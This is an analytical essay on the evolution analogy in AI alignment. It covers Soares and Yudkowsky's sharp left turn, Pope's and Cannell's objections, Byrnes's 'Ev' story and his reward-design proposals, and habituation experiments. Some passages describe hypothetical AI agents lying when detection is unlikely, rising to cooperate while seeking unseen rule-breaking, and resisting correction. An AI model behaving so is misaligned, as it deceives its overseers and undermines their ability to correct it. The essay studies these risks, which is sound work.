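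The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural selection shaped humans for fitness.
2. Humans pursue many things other than fitness, sometimes at its expense.
3. Training by designers resembles natural selection in the respects that led to this result.
4. Therefore, trained agents will pursue things that their designers did not intend.

The usual example is food. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that a liking for sweet and fatty foods led our ancestors to eat healthily, but that people later invented Oreos and Doritos. Better technology turned a small gap between what people pursued and what was good for them into a large one. The economist Robin Hanson paraphrases the book's core claim more generally in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), saying that knowing how selection or training produced a mind tells us little about what that mind will want in other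 conditions. His examples include ice cream, sucralose, contraception and the peacock's tail. The tail helps peacocks find mates, so it is evidence that the results of selection are hard to predict, but not that they reduce fitness.

The first premise is true in the limited sense that fitness explains which traits spread, though Sotala denies that fitness was ever a goal. The second is hard to dispute. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares hopes everyone will accept that people regularly trade fitness against other things they value. He separates this from the more controversial claim that the future would not be particularly good if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way ours include fitness. Most of the dispute is about the third premise.

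### Possible, likely, or by a particular mechanism

The conclusion could mean that trained agents can go wrong in this way, that they probably will, or that they will do so by the same mechanism as humans. These claims need different amounts of support.

Humans learned from a reward that stood in for fitness, and most of them don't want fitness. This one example is enough to show that an agent doesn't always come to want what its reward stood for. But designers no longer need evolution to show this, because they have plenty of cases of reward hacking in their own systems.

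Humans are only one species, so their case alone doesn't establish how often rewards fail or whether a designed reward is likely to. Other animals don't want fitness either, yet their behaviour mostly serves it in the conditions they are used to. Humans are unusual in how much they have changed their own conditions. If the evolutionary record carries over to AI, it therefore supports the narrower prediction that a reward is likely to fail when the agents that learn from it gain many options that didn't exist when the reward took shape.

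Yudkowsky, quoted at length in Steven Byrnes's *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), has also proposed a mechanism in which experience corrects false beliefs but not unintended desires. A monkey that expects fruit on the wrong hillside goes hungry and learns to look elsewhere. A person who wants ice cream more than grandchildren gets no such correction, because the ice cream tastes as good as they expected. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an agent's abilities will extend to new situations more reliably than its good behaviour. Soares calls the moment when this becomes obvious a "sharp left turn". An AI's abilities would suddenly spread to fields such as physics and bioengineering, but whatever had made it behave well would not carry over.

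*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, objects that they offer an analogy with evolution instead of a theory that data could refute. This is a fair objection to anyone who concludes from the analogy alone that disaster is likely. That conclusion also requires that designers can't spot unintended desires in time or can't remove them, perhaps because some appear only after the agent has gained new abilities or built other agents. Human evolution provides little evidence about these premises, because natural selection doesn't involve looking for problems.

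### Two ways to match the parts

People who use the analogy often disagree about what natural selection corresponds to in AI. It could correspond to the training process or to the people who design that process:

| In human evolution | If selection is like training | If selection is like a designer |
|---|---|---|
| **Natural selection** | The method that adjusts the model | The people who write the reward and training code |
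| **Genes** | The model's parameters | The reward and training code |
| **Learning within a lifetime** | What the model picks up during use | Training |
| **What an adult wants** | What the model pursues during use | What the model pursues after training |

The book mostly relies on the first comparison. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution to argue against the idea that we will end up with friendly AIs if we keep selecting ones that respond in a friendly way. They are aware that natural selection differs from gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network in small calculated steps. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 4* lists this difference among the questions the chapter covers.

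Byrnes prefers the second comparison because genes supply the liking for sweetness and people learn to like ice cream by eating it. This comparison also fits the evidence from animals better.

### Pope's objections

The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks both comparisons mislead. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, starts from what happens in one generation of animals. The animals learn throughout their lives, and when they die, nearly everything they learned disappears with them. Differences in how many offspring they left then slightly change which genes are common. Selection therefore shapes only the learning process and the reward circuitry, and each animal's experience shapes what it learns.

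Pope estimates how lopsided this arrangement is. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second and a generation lasts 20 years, the number of adjustments in one person's brain for each step of selection is

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.2 billion

Culture lets humans pass on some of this learning. Pope calculates that even if only one ten-thousandth of it survives, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. He thinks this explains why human abilities grew so suddenly. Lifetime learning had always been far faster than selection, but before culture, what an individual learned was lost when it died. AI developers have no similar untapped source of faster learning, because they already spend most of their computation on training one large model rather than on searching through millions of small ones.

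Pope argues that developers could repeat the human case only by building a learner whose reward didn't mention human aims, giving it about a billion times as much learning as the process that shaped it, and leaving it unsupervised. He thinks nobody sensible would do this, even if they cared only about ability. Researchers have tried training methods with an inner and an outer level of learning. One well-known method used between 10 and 40 times as much computation on the inner level as on the outer level, and later work got about the same performance with almost no inner-level computation.

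The figure of 1.2 billion suggests that selection could have supplied little of a person's knowledge. It is a poor measure of how much selection influences what people want, because a reward that selection shaped guides many of the brain's adjustments. When an engineer changes a penalty from −5 to 5, the model may then make a million updates in the direction favoured by that one edit. Comparing the number of edits with the number of updates would lead us to conclude that the engineer hardly matters. One step of selection also draws on the lives of a whole population, so it isn't equivalent to one adjustment in one brain.

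Pope also points out that natural selection never intervenes during an individual's lifetime. If a child starts refusing everything except sweets, nothing compares the child's diet with what fitness requires and corrects the reward. (The child's parents may intervene, but for their own reasons.) Designers can make such corrections to a model's reward, and they also choose which examples the model learns from.

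Pope's other main objection is that people today do their learning in the modern world. The usual version of the analogy treats them as trained by selection on the savannah and then released into the modern world, where they misbehave. Someone born in 1990, however, learned to eat in a world that already had ice cream. Pope describes ancestral and modern humans as two training runs of the same system on different data. Langosco and colleagues' simulated mouse, by contrast, learned where to go in one set of mazes and then entered mazes where the cheese was elsewhere. A modern person is more like a second mouse that learned from scratch in the new mazes. Pope concludes that human evolution is no guide to whether a trained model will keep behaving well after its release. He considers learning within a human lifetime more informative, though he calls that a very low bar.

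This objection rules out any direct inference from ice cream to models that misbehave after release. But an adult forager who tasted ice cream for the first time would probably enjoy it at once, because sweetness is a primary reward and adult brains go on learning from reward. So the human case falls between Pope's two descriptions. Its closest parallels in AI are an agent that keeps learning after release and a company that trains each new model on fresh data with an old reward, because in both the reward stays the same while the agent's experience changes.

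Pope argues that if we understand why humans turned out as they did, and the cause is absent from AI development, we should stop citing evolution altogether. He illustrates this with a story about engineers who worry that more powerful cars might explode, because cars from a firm called EVO-Inc. sometimes did. They investigate and find that insane space clowns run the firm and used landmines as hubcaps. Other manufacturers can learn almost nothing from this, since they can avoid such explosions by not fitting landmines.

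### How much evidence is left

"No evidence" is a very strong claim. If people everywhere had refused contraception, thought constantly about their descendants and paid fortunes to donate sperm, optimists about AI would surely have mentioned it. If that behavior would have made us more confident that trained agents adopt their designers' aims, what people actually do should make us at least slightly less confident.

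Some invented numbers show how slight the change might be. Let H be the hypothesis that designed rewards usually lead agents to pursue unintended things, and suppose we start at 50%. Let q be the probability that human evolution and AI training share whatever mechanism matters. If they share it, what we see in humans has a probability of 0.9 if H is true and 0.3 if it is false. If they don't share it, the probability is 0.6 either way. The human case then multiplies the odds of H by

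[0.9q + 0.6(1 − q)] ÷ [0.3q + 0.6(1 − q)]

If q is 0.5, our confidence in H rises from 50% to 62.5%. If q is 0.1, it rises only to 52.5%. It stays at 50% only if q is zero, so Pope's title is correct only if we are certain that the two cases have nothing relevant in common.

Pope would answer that we can become nearly certain by examining the mechanism, as the engineers did when they found the landmines. That is right in principle, but biologists don't understand the rise of human culture as well as Pope's engineers understand hubcaps. Many animals pass things on without genes. For example, young animals copy their parents, and beavers inherit dams. Monkeys have neurons that respond both when the monkey does something and when it sees another do the same, and these make up about 10% of the neurons in some areas of the cortex. If these neurons help with imitation, our ancestors could probably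 pass on learned skills long before culture took off, so something else must have been missing.

Humans' sudden gain in success may have come from a particular invention rather than greater mental capacity. Suppose that anyone who recited exactly the right 128 binary digits could cast a spell that raised their fitness by half. People could have had good enough memories for this for a million years without finding the digits, and their fortunes would change suddenly when somebody did. Symbolic language could have been a discovery of this kind. Pope's defenders can reply that imitation without language carries little general knowledge, so language first made it possible to pass on much of it. That may well be true, but it also makes a sudden jump from one innovation more plausible, and AI developers can't easily rule out a similar jump in AI.

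This dispute bears more on the speed of the change than on the rewards. On either account, people invented new foods and contraceptives faster than selection could alter what they found rewarding.

Pope's three conditions are also stricter than the argument needs. An agent could acquire unintended aims without anyone deliberately building it to have them, or without a billion times as much learning as its designers put into its reward. It could acquire them even under supervision, if the supervision is too weak. Natural selection, for example, does supervise human culture. A religious movement that requires celibacy can't grow by having children, so it has to keep finding recruits. But this check takes generations to work and matters less as cultures change faster.

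A fresh training run is also only partly reassuring. If the same reward produces such different people on the savannah and in a city, what an agent wants depends heavily on what it encounters while learning. Each new generation of AI models learns from different data and has new abilities, so its designers can't assume that it will resemble the last one.

Language models now often reason at length before they answer. This bears only a limited resemblance to the learner running inside a learner that Pope's conditions require, though some people see it as one. Designers can often read and score the reasoning as well as the answer, and the model starts each problem with everything it learned in training, whereas a baby starts without its parents' knowledge.

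### Cannell's case that evolution succeeded

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), the AI writer Jacob Cannell argues that human evolution is a success story. He measures success by how many copies of human genes exist. There are about 8 billion people and only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, so humans score more than 10,000 times as high as a typical great ape species. On this view, it doesn't matter that some people use condoms or that no one consciously maximizes fitness, because evolution works on whole populations and can succeed even when most individuals fail. The rise of intelligence could have led people to stop reproducing and die out, but the human population grew instead.

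Cannell adds that we find no ruins of other species' civilisations, such as those of clever dinosaurs that suddenly vanished, though we might expect to if intelligence usually ended this way. But the lack of ruins is just as easy to explain if almost no species ever became that intelligent, in which case there have been very few trials. Cannell also concedes that we could not have observed our own extinction, so our survival is weaker evidence than it looks.

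The main objection, which several readers made in reply, is that selection doesn't favour large numbers. It favours gene variants that become more common relative to their rivals. One critic imagined a gene that helps its carriers slightly while harming everyone in the species a little. To put numbers on it, suppose that p is the share of animals with the gene, and that

offspring per non-carrier = 1.1 × (1 − 0.2p)

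offspring per carrier = 1.05 × offspring per non-carrier

We can ignore sex and say that an animal replaces itself if it leaves one offspring. When the gene is rare, the population grows by about 10% a generation. Carriers always leave 5% more offspring than non-carriers, so the gene spreads until every animal has it. Each animal then leaves 1.05 × 1.1 × 0.8, or about 0.92, offspring, and the population shrinks by 8% a generation, so the species may die out even though selection has worked as it always does.

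Cannell replied that species compete too, so those with such genes tend to disappear. This happens, but species arise and die out far less often than individuals, so selection among species is usually much weaker. People do poorly by the standard of relative frequency, since few try to spread their genes further even though they know how, for example by donating sperm or eggs. Cannell's critics are right about how selection works, but human desires haven't so far led to the kind of collapse the analogy suggests, as Cannell points out.

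A designer's intentions would settle this dispute. If a company wants a chatbot to give honest advice, a dishonest chatbot is a failure even if it runs on a billion phones. Nobody wanted anything from human evolution, so its success or failure depends on whether we score it by numbers or by relative frequency. Designers therefore can't use the analogy to learn how well an author's intentions usually fare.

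### Giving evolution an author

One way to fix the analogy is to replace natural selection with a process that has an aim. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to the book, argues that training a model for a particular task is more like breeding than natural selection. Dog breeders have been fairly successful, since most dogs are friendly in many situations that no breeder tested.

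But dogs never take control from their breeders. Humans went from having a few options to having an enormous number, and the argument from evolution depends on that change. A breeder can't find out what a dog would do if it controlled its own food supply and its owner's bank account. Testing people is hard for the same reason. We can give someone a little power and see how they use it, but they may behave differently with a lot. We could stage a test in which they seem to have become emperor of the galaxy, but they wouldn't believe it. Breeding therefore supports optimism about agents whose options stay within the range their designers can test.

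Byrnes, who studies neuroscience with AI safety in mind, offers a different substitute, which he has set out in an online comment and more fully in the 2025 essay. He agrees with Pope that evolution is too unlike AI training to teach designers much. So he imagines that a demigod called Ev designed humans 100,000 years ago and wanted them to have high fitness. (Since fitness is relative, Ev can't raise everyone's at once. She wants each person to do about as well as they could while the rest of the species stays the same.)

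Ev first gives humans a powerful ability to learn. She then writes their primary rewards, with a sensible reason for each. She makes injury painful so that they will avoid it. She puts a sugar detector on the tongue and connects it to a reward that grows with hunger. She tries her design on groups of people in Africa and adjusts it until they live as she hoped, then leaves and comes back in 2025.

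Much of what Ev finds surprises her. Some people care intensely about the position of Jupiter or the exact design of a tattoo. People sell ice cream and cola all over the world, and they satisfy a drive to explore by playing video games indoors. Some have started to alter her design. They take Ozempic because they don't like the appetite she gave them, Adderall because they don't like how they pay attention, and hormones to avoid pregnancy. She had seen a few drugs and simple forms of contraception in her tests, but she hadn't expected anything on this scale.

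The story keeps the reward fixed and changes only its author. Ev's humans have the same brains, likes and surroundings as real ones, so they do the same things. A person eating ice cream isn't affected by whether a demigod or a long history of hungry ancestors made sugar sweet. So an author with a goal and good reasons isn't enough to prevent these outcomes. Foresight can help only by changing the reward the author writes or what the author does afterwards.

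Byrnes doesn't specify Ev's exact goal, but whether she should be pleased depends on it. Suppose that people one day replace their DNA with a different molecule that carries the same information and never causes cancer. This would be fine if Ev wanted copies of the information but a catastrophe if she wanted DNA, and she would have designed the same humans in either case. Similarly, Alice could have written the same reward for her robot whether or not she minded lava, because she tested it on ground without any.

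The story's force comes partly from the assumption that Ev, with all her foresight, would write the same rewards that blind selection produced. Byrnes considers the objection that Ev is rather stupid, since she could have predicted many of the surprises. He replies that hindsight makes them look easier to predict than they were, and that some AI programmers will be careless too. Both replies are reasonable, but a cleverer Ev would still have done better. Even without foreseeing ice cream, she could have noticed that people cook and mix their food, and made very sweet things less rewarding after a few mouthfuls.

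The larger assumption is that Ev goes away for 100,000 years, or about 5,000 generations. She answers no questions and corrects nothing while she is gone. If she had come back every 20 years, she would have seen farming, sugar refining and the first ice cream as they appeared, and could have changed the reward each time. Byrnes's scenario therefore leaves out the ability to revise a reward, which is one of the largest differences between designers and natural selection.

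Byrnes acknowledges that supervision would make a difference. But he expects that people will eventually let AI agents act and invent things without understanding or approving each step. Ev's absence from the story represents that decision, so the analogy is only as good as his prediction. He also doubts that testing before release could replace supervision. He points out that he has seen a great deal of human behaviour and can examine his own mind, yet still has no idea what humanity will be like in the far future.

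Byrnes argues that humans are so hard for Ev to predict because they can produce new ideas, pick out the ones that make sense, and build on them without limit. He thinks Pope concentrates on how people pass ideas on and neglects these other abilities. Because people can keep building on ideas, Byrnes sees the human jump as ongoing, and expects Ev would be even more shocked if she left for another 100,000 years and then returned. In early 2025 he thought publicly available AI models didn't have this combination of abilities to any significant degree. By late 2026 AI systems had proved famous conjectures in mathematics, so the gap has narrowed, at least where a computer can check the results.

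More frequent visits might not have been enough for Ev either, because people who enjoy their food would object if she tried to take the pleasure away, and by 2025 they would have the means to resist. Pausing a training run is much easier than correcting an agent that anticipates the correction and doesn't want it.

### Which differences depend on the author

Ev also provides a way to sort the differences people have pointed out between human evolution and AI training. A difference depends on the author if putting Ev in the place of natural selection could remove it, and otherwise it has some other source.

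| Difference between human evolution and AI training | Could Ev remove it? | Does it depend on the author? |
|---|---|---|
| Designers can judge cases that haven't happened yet | Yes, she can picture ice cream before it exists | Yes |
| Designers can step in while the agent is learning | Yes, by staying to watch | Yes |
| Designers can choose what the agent learns from | Yes, by arranging people's surroundings | Yes |
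| Designers can reject agents that try to spread or gain power | Yes, if she doesn't want such agents | Yes |
| A brain makes about 1.2 billion adjustments for each step of selection | No, if she revises the reward once a generation | No |
| A brain's learning mostly dies with it, but a model's is easy to copy | No, while people have ordinary brains | No |
| Modern people learn afresh in a new world | No, while they are born without knowledge | No |
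| Language models meet the designer's concepts in their training text | Only partly | Partly |

Pope's number and his point about fresh training runs concern how brains learn, and they would apply equally if somebody had designed the human species. His point that selection never intervenes concerns the reward's author, and it bears most directly on whether designers can avoid evolution's results.

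The last row is mixed because it depends on both the author and the agent. People 100,000 years ago couldn't have wanted inclusive fitness, a concept that biologists defined only in 1964. Ev, unlike natural selection, could have tried to explain it to them, but they might not have understood. A language model has read about honesty and harm before its designers reward it for anything, so they can use these concepts to tell it what they want, though it may still not want the same things.

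Some people expect good behaviour to extend further than ability, mainly because designers can judge cases in advance. Byrnes attributes this view to Pope and to Beren Millidge, another writer on AI. It is usually easier to say what we want than to bring it about. For instance, Byrnes has no idea how to make a super-plague, but he is firmly against it, and designers can train a model to share that view before anyone knows how to make one. However, Byrnes worries that an agent's motives may not survive when its ideas and options change as much as ours have.

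The differences that depend on the author are all things designers can do, and they matter only if designers do them. A company that writes a careful reward, tests its agents in familiar conditions and then leaves them to work alone for years has put itself in Ev's position. If those agents keep learning and inventing while they work, human history is a better guide to what may happen than it is for a company that keeps watching and can still change the reward.

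## Whether evolved rewards are worth copying

Human evolution may give designers something to copy as well as a warning, because the reward function that leads people to eat too much ice cream also leads some of them to care about strangers. Steven Byrnes, who used the story of Ev to argue that designed rewards can go badly wrong, has also spent years trying to work out how human rewards produce compassion and respect for norms. His essay *Reward function design* treats human social instincts as apparent proof that a reward function can produce an agent that isn't ruthless. These instincts have that effect only some of the time, but designers who understood them might be able to improve on them.

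### The drives a designer could include

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. He estimates that more than 90% of it, including the cortex, starts out with no useful knowledge and learns during life. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains instincts that genes specify, and it sends reward signals to the part that learns. In *Two subsystems*, which he last revised in January 2026, he sorts the primary rewards (he calls them innate drives) that programmers could give an AI with a similar structure:

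| Kind of drive | Examples | Would programmers include it by default? |
|---|---|---|
| **Needed for general intelligence** | Curiosity, perhaps an inborn interest in people and language | Yes |
| **Other human drives** | Compassion, guilt, a sense of fairness, hunger, fear of spiders | No, they would first have to find out how it works |
| **Drives that no animal has** | Increasing a company's bank balance, inventing a better solar cell | Yes |

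Byrnes doesn't think intelligence requires compassion, because he has known people he describes as high-functioning sociopaths. They could carry out elaborate plans and explain what is just, but justice didn't motivate them. He therefore expects programmers to leave compassion out and reward the results they want. For example, a reward for a higher bank balance would work well until the agent realised it could raise the balance by borrowing money or hacking the bank.

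His evidence about sociopaths is anecdotal, and he thinks they have some social instincts. The evidence suggests that people can be intelligent even when these instincts differ greatly, but not that a mind could develop without any of them.

### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on an agent's visible actions or on the state of the world. He thinks nearly all reward functions in AI research are behaviorist, and that they give the same reward to an agent that doesn't lie and one that lies without getting caught.

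Suppose that a lie gains an agent 1 and costs it 10 if someone detects it. If p is the chance of detection, the average result of lying is

1 − 10p

When p, the chance that a lie is caught, is 0.2, lying lowers the agent's reward by 1 on average. If the agent gets better at hiding its lies and p falls to 0.05, lying raises its reward by 0.5 on average. Byrnes expects a capable agent with such a reward to act cooperatively while looking for chances to break the rules unseen. This may not be inevitable for language models, since training on ethical advice improved Claude's behaviour in situations very unlike the advice. But that training relied more on example answers than on rewards.

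Human compassion works even when nobody is watching. In *Reward function design*, Byrnes imagines a supernatural being that offers to give his spouse a bubble tea if he lets it vaporise a planet of happy aliens. He would refuse even though nobody would ever know, because the thought of the aliens' suffering is unpleasant in itself.

Byrnes uses a simpler example to explain how a thought can be unpleasant. Genes can build a detector for the sight of a large spider, but not for the belief that one is behind the sofa. If only the sight were unpleasant, people could solve the problem by closing their eyes. He proposes that part of the brain learns to predict the inborn reaction from whatever the person is thinking, and that this prediction can itself produce a punishment.

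Byrnes suggests an explanation for why people don't gradually learn to ignore the suffering of those they can't see. In this account, the brain's learned detector of other people changes only when inborn cues, such as a face or a voice, show that someone is there. At other times, the detector still responds to thoughts about people but doesn't learn from them.

### How genes could reward an idea

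Adam Marblestone proposed in 2016 that evolution had given the brain many specialised training signals. He supports Byrnes's approach in *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an article in Asterisk. The title is a response to the "bitter lesson", Rich Sutton's 2019 observation that simple methods with enormous computing power outperform hand-crafted ones. Marblestone thinks AI researchers have largely mastered how to build networks and make them learn, but have neglected what signals to train them on.

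Marblestone gives the example of making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. He would feel ashamed, but his genes can't contain the concept of a scientist or specify which neurons will come to represent one. In Byrnes's theory, circuits called Thought Assessors link learned concepts to innate reactions. Babies, for instance, laugh when they sense a little danger but are basically safe, as when someone tickles them. An assessor learns to predict the laugh from the signals of many neurons, keeping the connections that help and weakening the others. As the child's understanding grows, the assessor can respond to more abstract combinations of danger and safety, such as a joke about an awkward situation.

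Songbirds provide some of the best evidence that a reward can depend on something inside the brain. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches the remembered one, but these error signals are suppressed when it sings to a mate. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre. These findings make the general picture more plausible, but they don't show that people have the compassion circuit Byrnes describes.

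According to the Asterisk essay, neuroscientists are far from confirming the details of Byrnes's theory and may need huge brain-mapping projects to test it. Marblestone suggests comparing related species with different social instincts. He wants designers to imitate the brain's way of teaching itself rather than copy the brain exactly. He also concedes that if large language models can reach general intelligence, Byrnes's theory may have little to offer AI safety. This concession matters more now that language models have become much more capable.

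### Many rewards instead of one

Genes are slow and perceive nothing, but animals' brains mostly act in ways that spread them. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller compares this with the hope that AI systems far more capable than humans will serve human interests.

Miller argues that brains serve genes through many specific rewards rather than a single reward for reproductive success. For example, animals have inborn preferences for mates that are the right species and age and aren't close relatives. He recommends dividing AI alignment into similarly specific problems, such as resisting cyberattacks, sharing energy with people and looking after children.

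Specific rewards still have to work together. Byrnes replied to Miller that someone choosing between television and the gym has to weigh many considerations but can do only one of the two. The flattering version of ChatGPT also showed that changes that each look beneficial can have bad results when combined.

Miller warns that the animals alive today descend from rare successes among an enormous number of failures, and that designers can't tolerate so many. Byrnes points out that natural selection solves every problem by trial and error on a huge scale, whether an engineer would find it easy or hard. We therefore can't judge how difficult the problem is for designers from the number of failures.

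### Whether robots can have emotions

Moss (2016), in *Genes, affect, and reason*, argues that emotions depend on the bodies and reproductive lives of evolved organisms, so robots can have them in name only. Disgust, for example, evolved to stop animals from swallowing harmful things, and it involves nausea and gagging. Cynthia Breazeal and Rodney Brooks designed an artificial version for a robot called Kismet to signal that it rejected an unwanted stimulus. But Kismet has no stomach, and if its job were to clean up animal waste, it would have to approach the waste instead of withdrawing. Moss concludes that "disgust" is a misleading name for the robot's state.

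A designer could copy part of what an emotion does without reproducing the emotion. Byrnes needs a rule that makes other people's suffering count against an action, and such a rule might work in an agent with no stomach or hormones.

Moss also predicts that a robot without emotions to narrow its options would struggle with everyday judgements, such as whether a child can eat food that has fallen on the floor. Language models can now discuss such questions sensibly, which counts against this prediction, though it doesn't show that they care about the child.

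### Kindness with conditions

Natural selection favours kindness when it helps to spread the genes behind it, so evolved kindness is selective. *The Benefits and Costs of Empathy in Moral Decision Making*, a 2025 handbook chapter, reviews evidence that people who share another's distress often help, but that this response varies with group membership and intimacy. Nearly all mammals and birds care for their young, but the young later care for their parents in only a few species. *Will AI treat us as its “parents”?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, makes this point in response to the hope that AI will feel grateful to humanity.

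*Social drives 1* describes how Byrnes thinks these conditions work. People find a friend's happiness rewarding and a friend's suffering unpleasant. For an enemy this is reversed, so suffering is pleasant to watch. The response is also weaker towards people who seem unimportant. Because the thought of suffering is unpleasant, people have a reason to think about something else. A reward that depends on thoughts may stop an agent from benefiting by hiding what it does, but it also gives the agent a reason to avoid thinking about the harm.

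Byrnes wants designers to leave out spite and the urge to pick fights. He believes the brain's circuits for compassion and spite are separable, though he expects side effects from removing one of them. Other good and bad instincts may be impossible to separate.

Some human honesty may also depend on the risk of exposure. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes says that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed. An AI far more powerful than people might face no such risk. But people can also care about how they would look to a fictional character, who can't expose them. Byrnes went back and forth for a long time on how serious this problem is.

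### A different body and childhood

Even an exact copy of human rewards could produce different behaviour in a machine, because human instincts normally develop in a human body, among other people, and at human speed. An AI might also have ten times as many simulated neurons as a person, and Byrnes doesn't know whether greater intelligence would change its motives.

Raising an AI in a loving family wouldn't be enough. *Two paths forward* points out that people have tried this with wolves and chimpanzees, sometimes with gruesome results. Yudkowsky compares the idea to exposing an animal to cold weather in the hope that it will grow thicker fur, which works only if the animal already has the machinery to grow fur in response to cold.

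Upbringing still matters, since people from different cultures have different ideas of a good life. Designers can choose an AI's early surroundings, but if it keeps learning, it will also learn from later experiences, not all of which they can choose. Byrnes compares such an AI to a child who grows up, moves to a distant city and finds that other habits suit them better.

### Testing habituation and comparison

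Some features of human reward are simple enough to test in artificial learners now. People get used to good fortune and compare what they have with what they want. Rayo and Becker explained a moving reference point by the brain's limited scale of happiness. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, asked whether habituation and comparison could also help an agent learn, even without such limits. They used this reward:

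reward = w₁ × r + w₂ × (r − Q) + w₃ × (r − ρ)

Here r is the task reward, Q is the agent's current estimate of the value of the action it took, and ρ is an aspiration level that the designer sets. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ range from 0 to 1. Dubey and colleagues tried 1,330 combinations of weights, along with different aspiration levels, and compared how much task reward the agents collected.

The agents looked for food on a grid with walls, poison and traps. They received 1 for each step on the food square, −1 on poison and 0 elsewhere. The table gives average scores for the best agent of each type. Lives differed in length, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

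| Environment | Task reward only | Comparison only | Habituation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, food stays in place | 1,322 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Small grid, food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 2,669 | 2,846 |
| Large grid, agent moves to a random square after each meal | Very low | 103 | 130 |

Comparing each reward with a standard, ρ, helps because it makes agents explore, as small penalties did in Singh and colleagues' hungry-thirsty experiment. If ρ is 0.95, an empty square gives a reward of −0.95, so the agent prefers squares it hasn't visited until it finds food.

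Comparing reward with an aspiration level also helps agents leave when the food moves. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that gets 1 at every step on the food square eventually values the square at 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99), or 100. After the food has gone, the agent takes a long time to unlearn such a high value. If an aspiration level of 0.95 is subtracted from the reward, each step on the food brings only 0.05, so the value settles at 5. When the food disappears, the agent gets −0.95 a step and soon moves on.

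The same reward could do harm. In a simpler version of the large grid, the agent returned to the start after every meal. Under comparison alone, the starting squares came to seem so bad that the agent avoided the food that would send it back there. From a square right next to the food, its preferred route took three steps instead of one. Habituation reduced this problem because the agent came to expect little from the starting squares and was no longer disappointed to find nothing there.

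In another experiment, agents chose repeatedly among ten options with almost identical average payoffs. Comparison didn't improve their choices, but it lowered the reward they experienced. When payoffs changed constantly, agents with a fixed aspiration level did worse than agents given only the plain task reward, averaging a total of about 30,900 against 32,200. Agents whose aspiration level kept rising did best, at 34,600, though the reward they experienced kept falling. Dubey and colleagues treat this reward as a rough measure of happiness and compare the result to endless wanting.

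These results show that habituation and comparison can help simple learners, but not that either evolved for this reason. The benefits depended on careful tuning. With comparison alone, the best aspiration level was 0.9 on the small grid where agents could stay with the food, and 0.05 when they had to find it again after every meal. A designer may also have better tools. When ten options had clearly different, unchanging payoffs, a standard method that favours uncertain options scored 4,876, compared with 4,796 for the best comparison-based agent.

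### What copying requires

Dubey and colleagues could copy habituation because they could write it as a subtraction. They needed a rule that a program could follow, but they didn't need to know which neurons were involved. Nobody can yet write such a rule for compassion. Citing evolution as a warning of failure requires much less knowledge, because we don't need to know how the brain makes sex rewarding to see that people use contraception.

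*Two paths forward* explains why observing kind people isn't enough. If an AI were like humans in every respect, designers could predict its behaviour from human behaviour. Since it won't be, they need to know how inborn drives and experience combine to produce moral intuitions. Byrnes says explaining this would fill a textbook that nobody has written. He called the 2024 version of his theory a sketch, and the latest version, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), is still a sketch.

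He hopes that a small part of the circuitry accounts for most human social behaviour. But a partial copy could be dangerous if the missing part normally restrains the rest. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* gives the example of a powerful AI that finds human pleasure rewarding but lacks the human desire for approval. He thinks this desire leads people to respect one another's wishes. Without it, the AI might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips.
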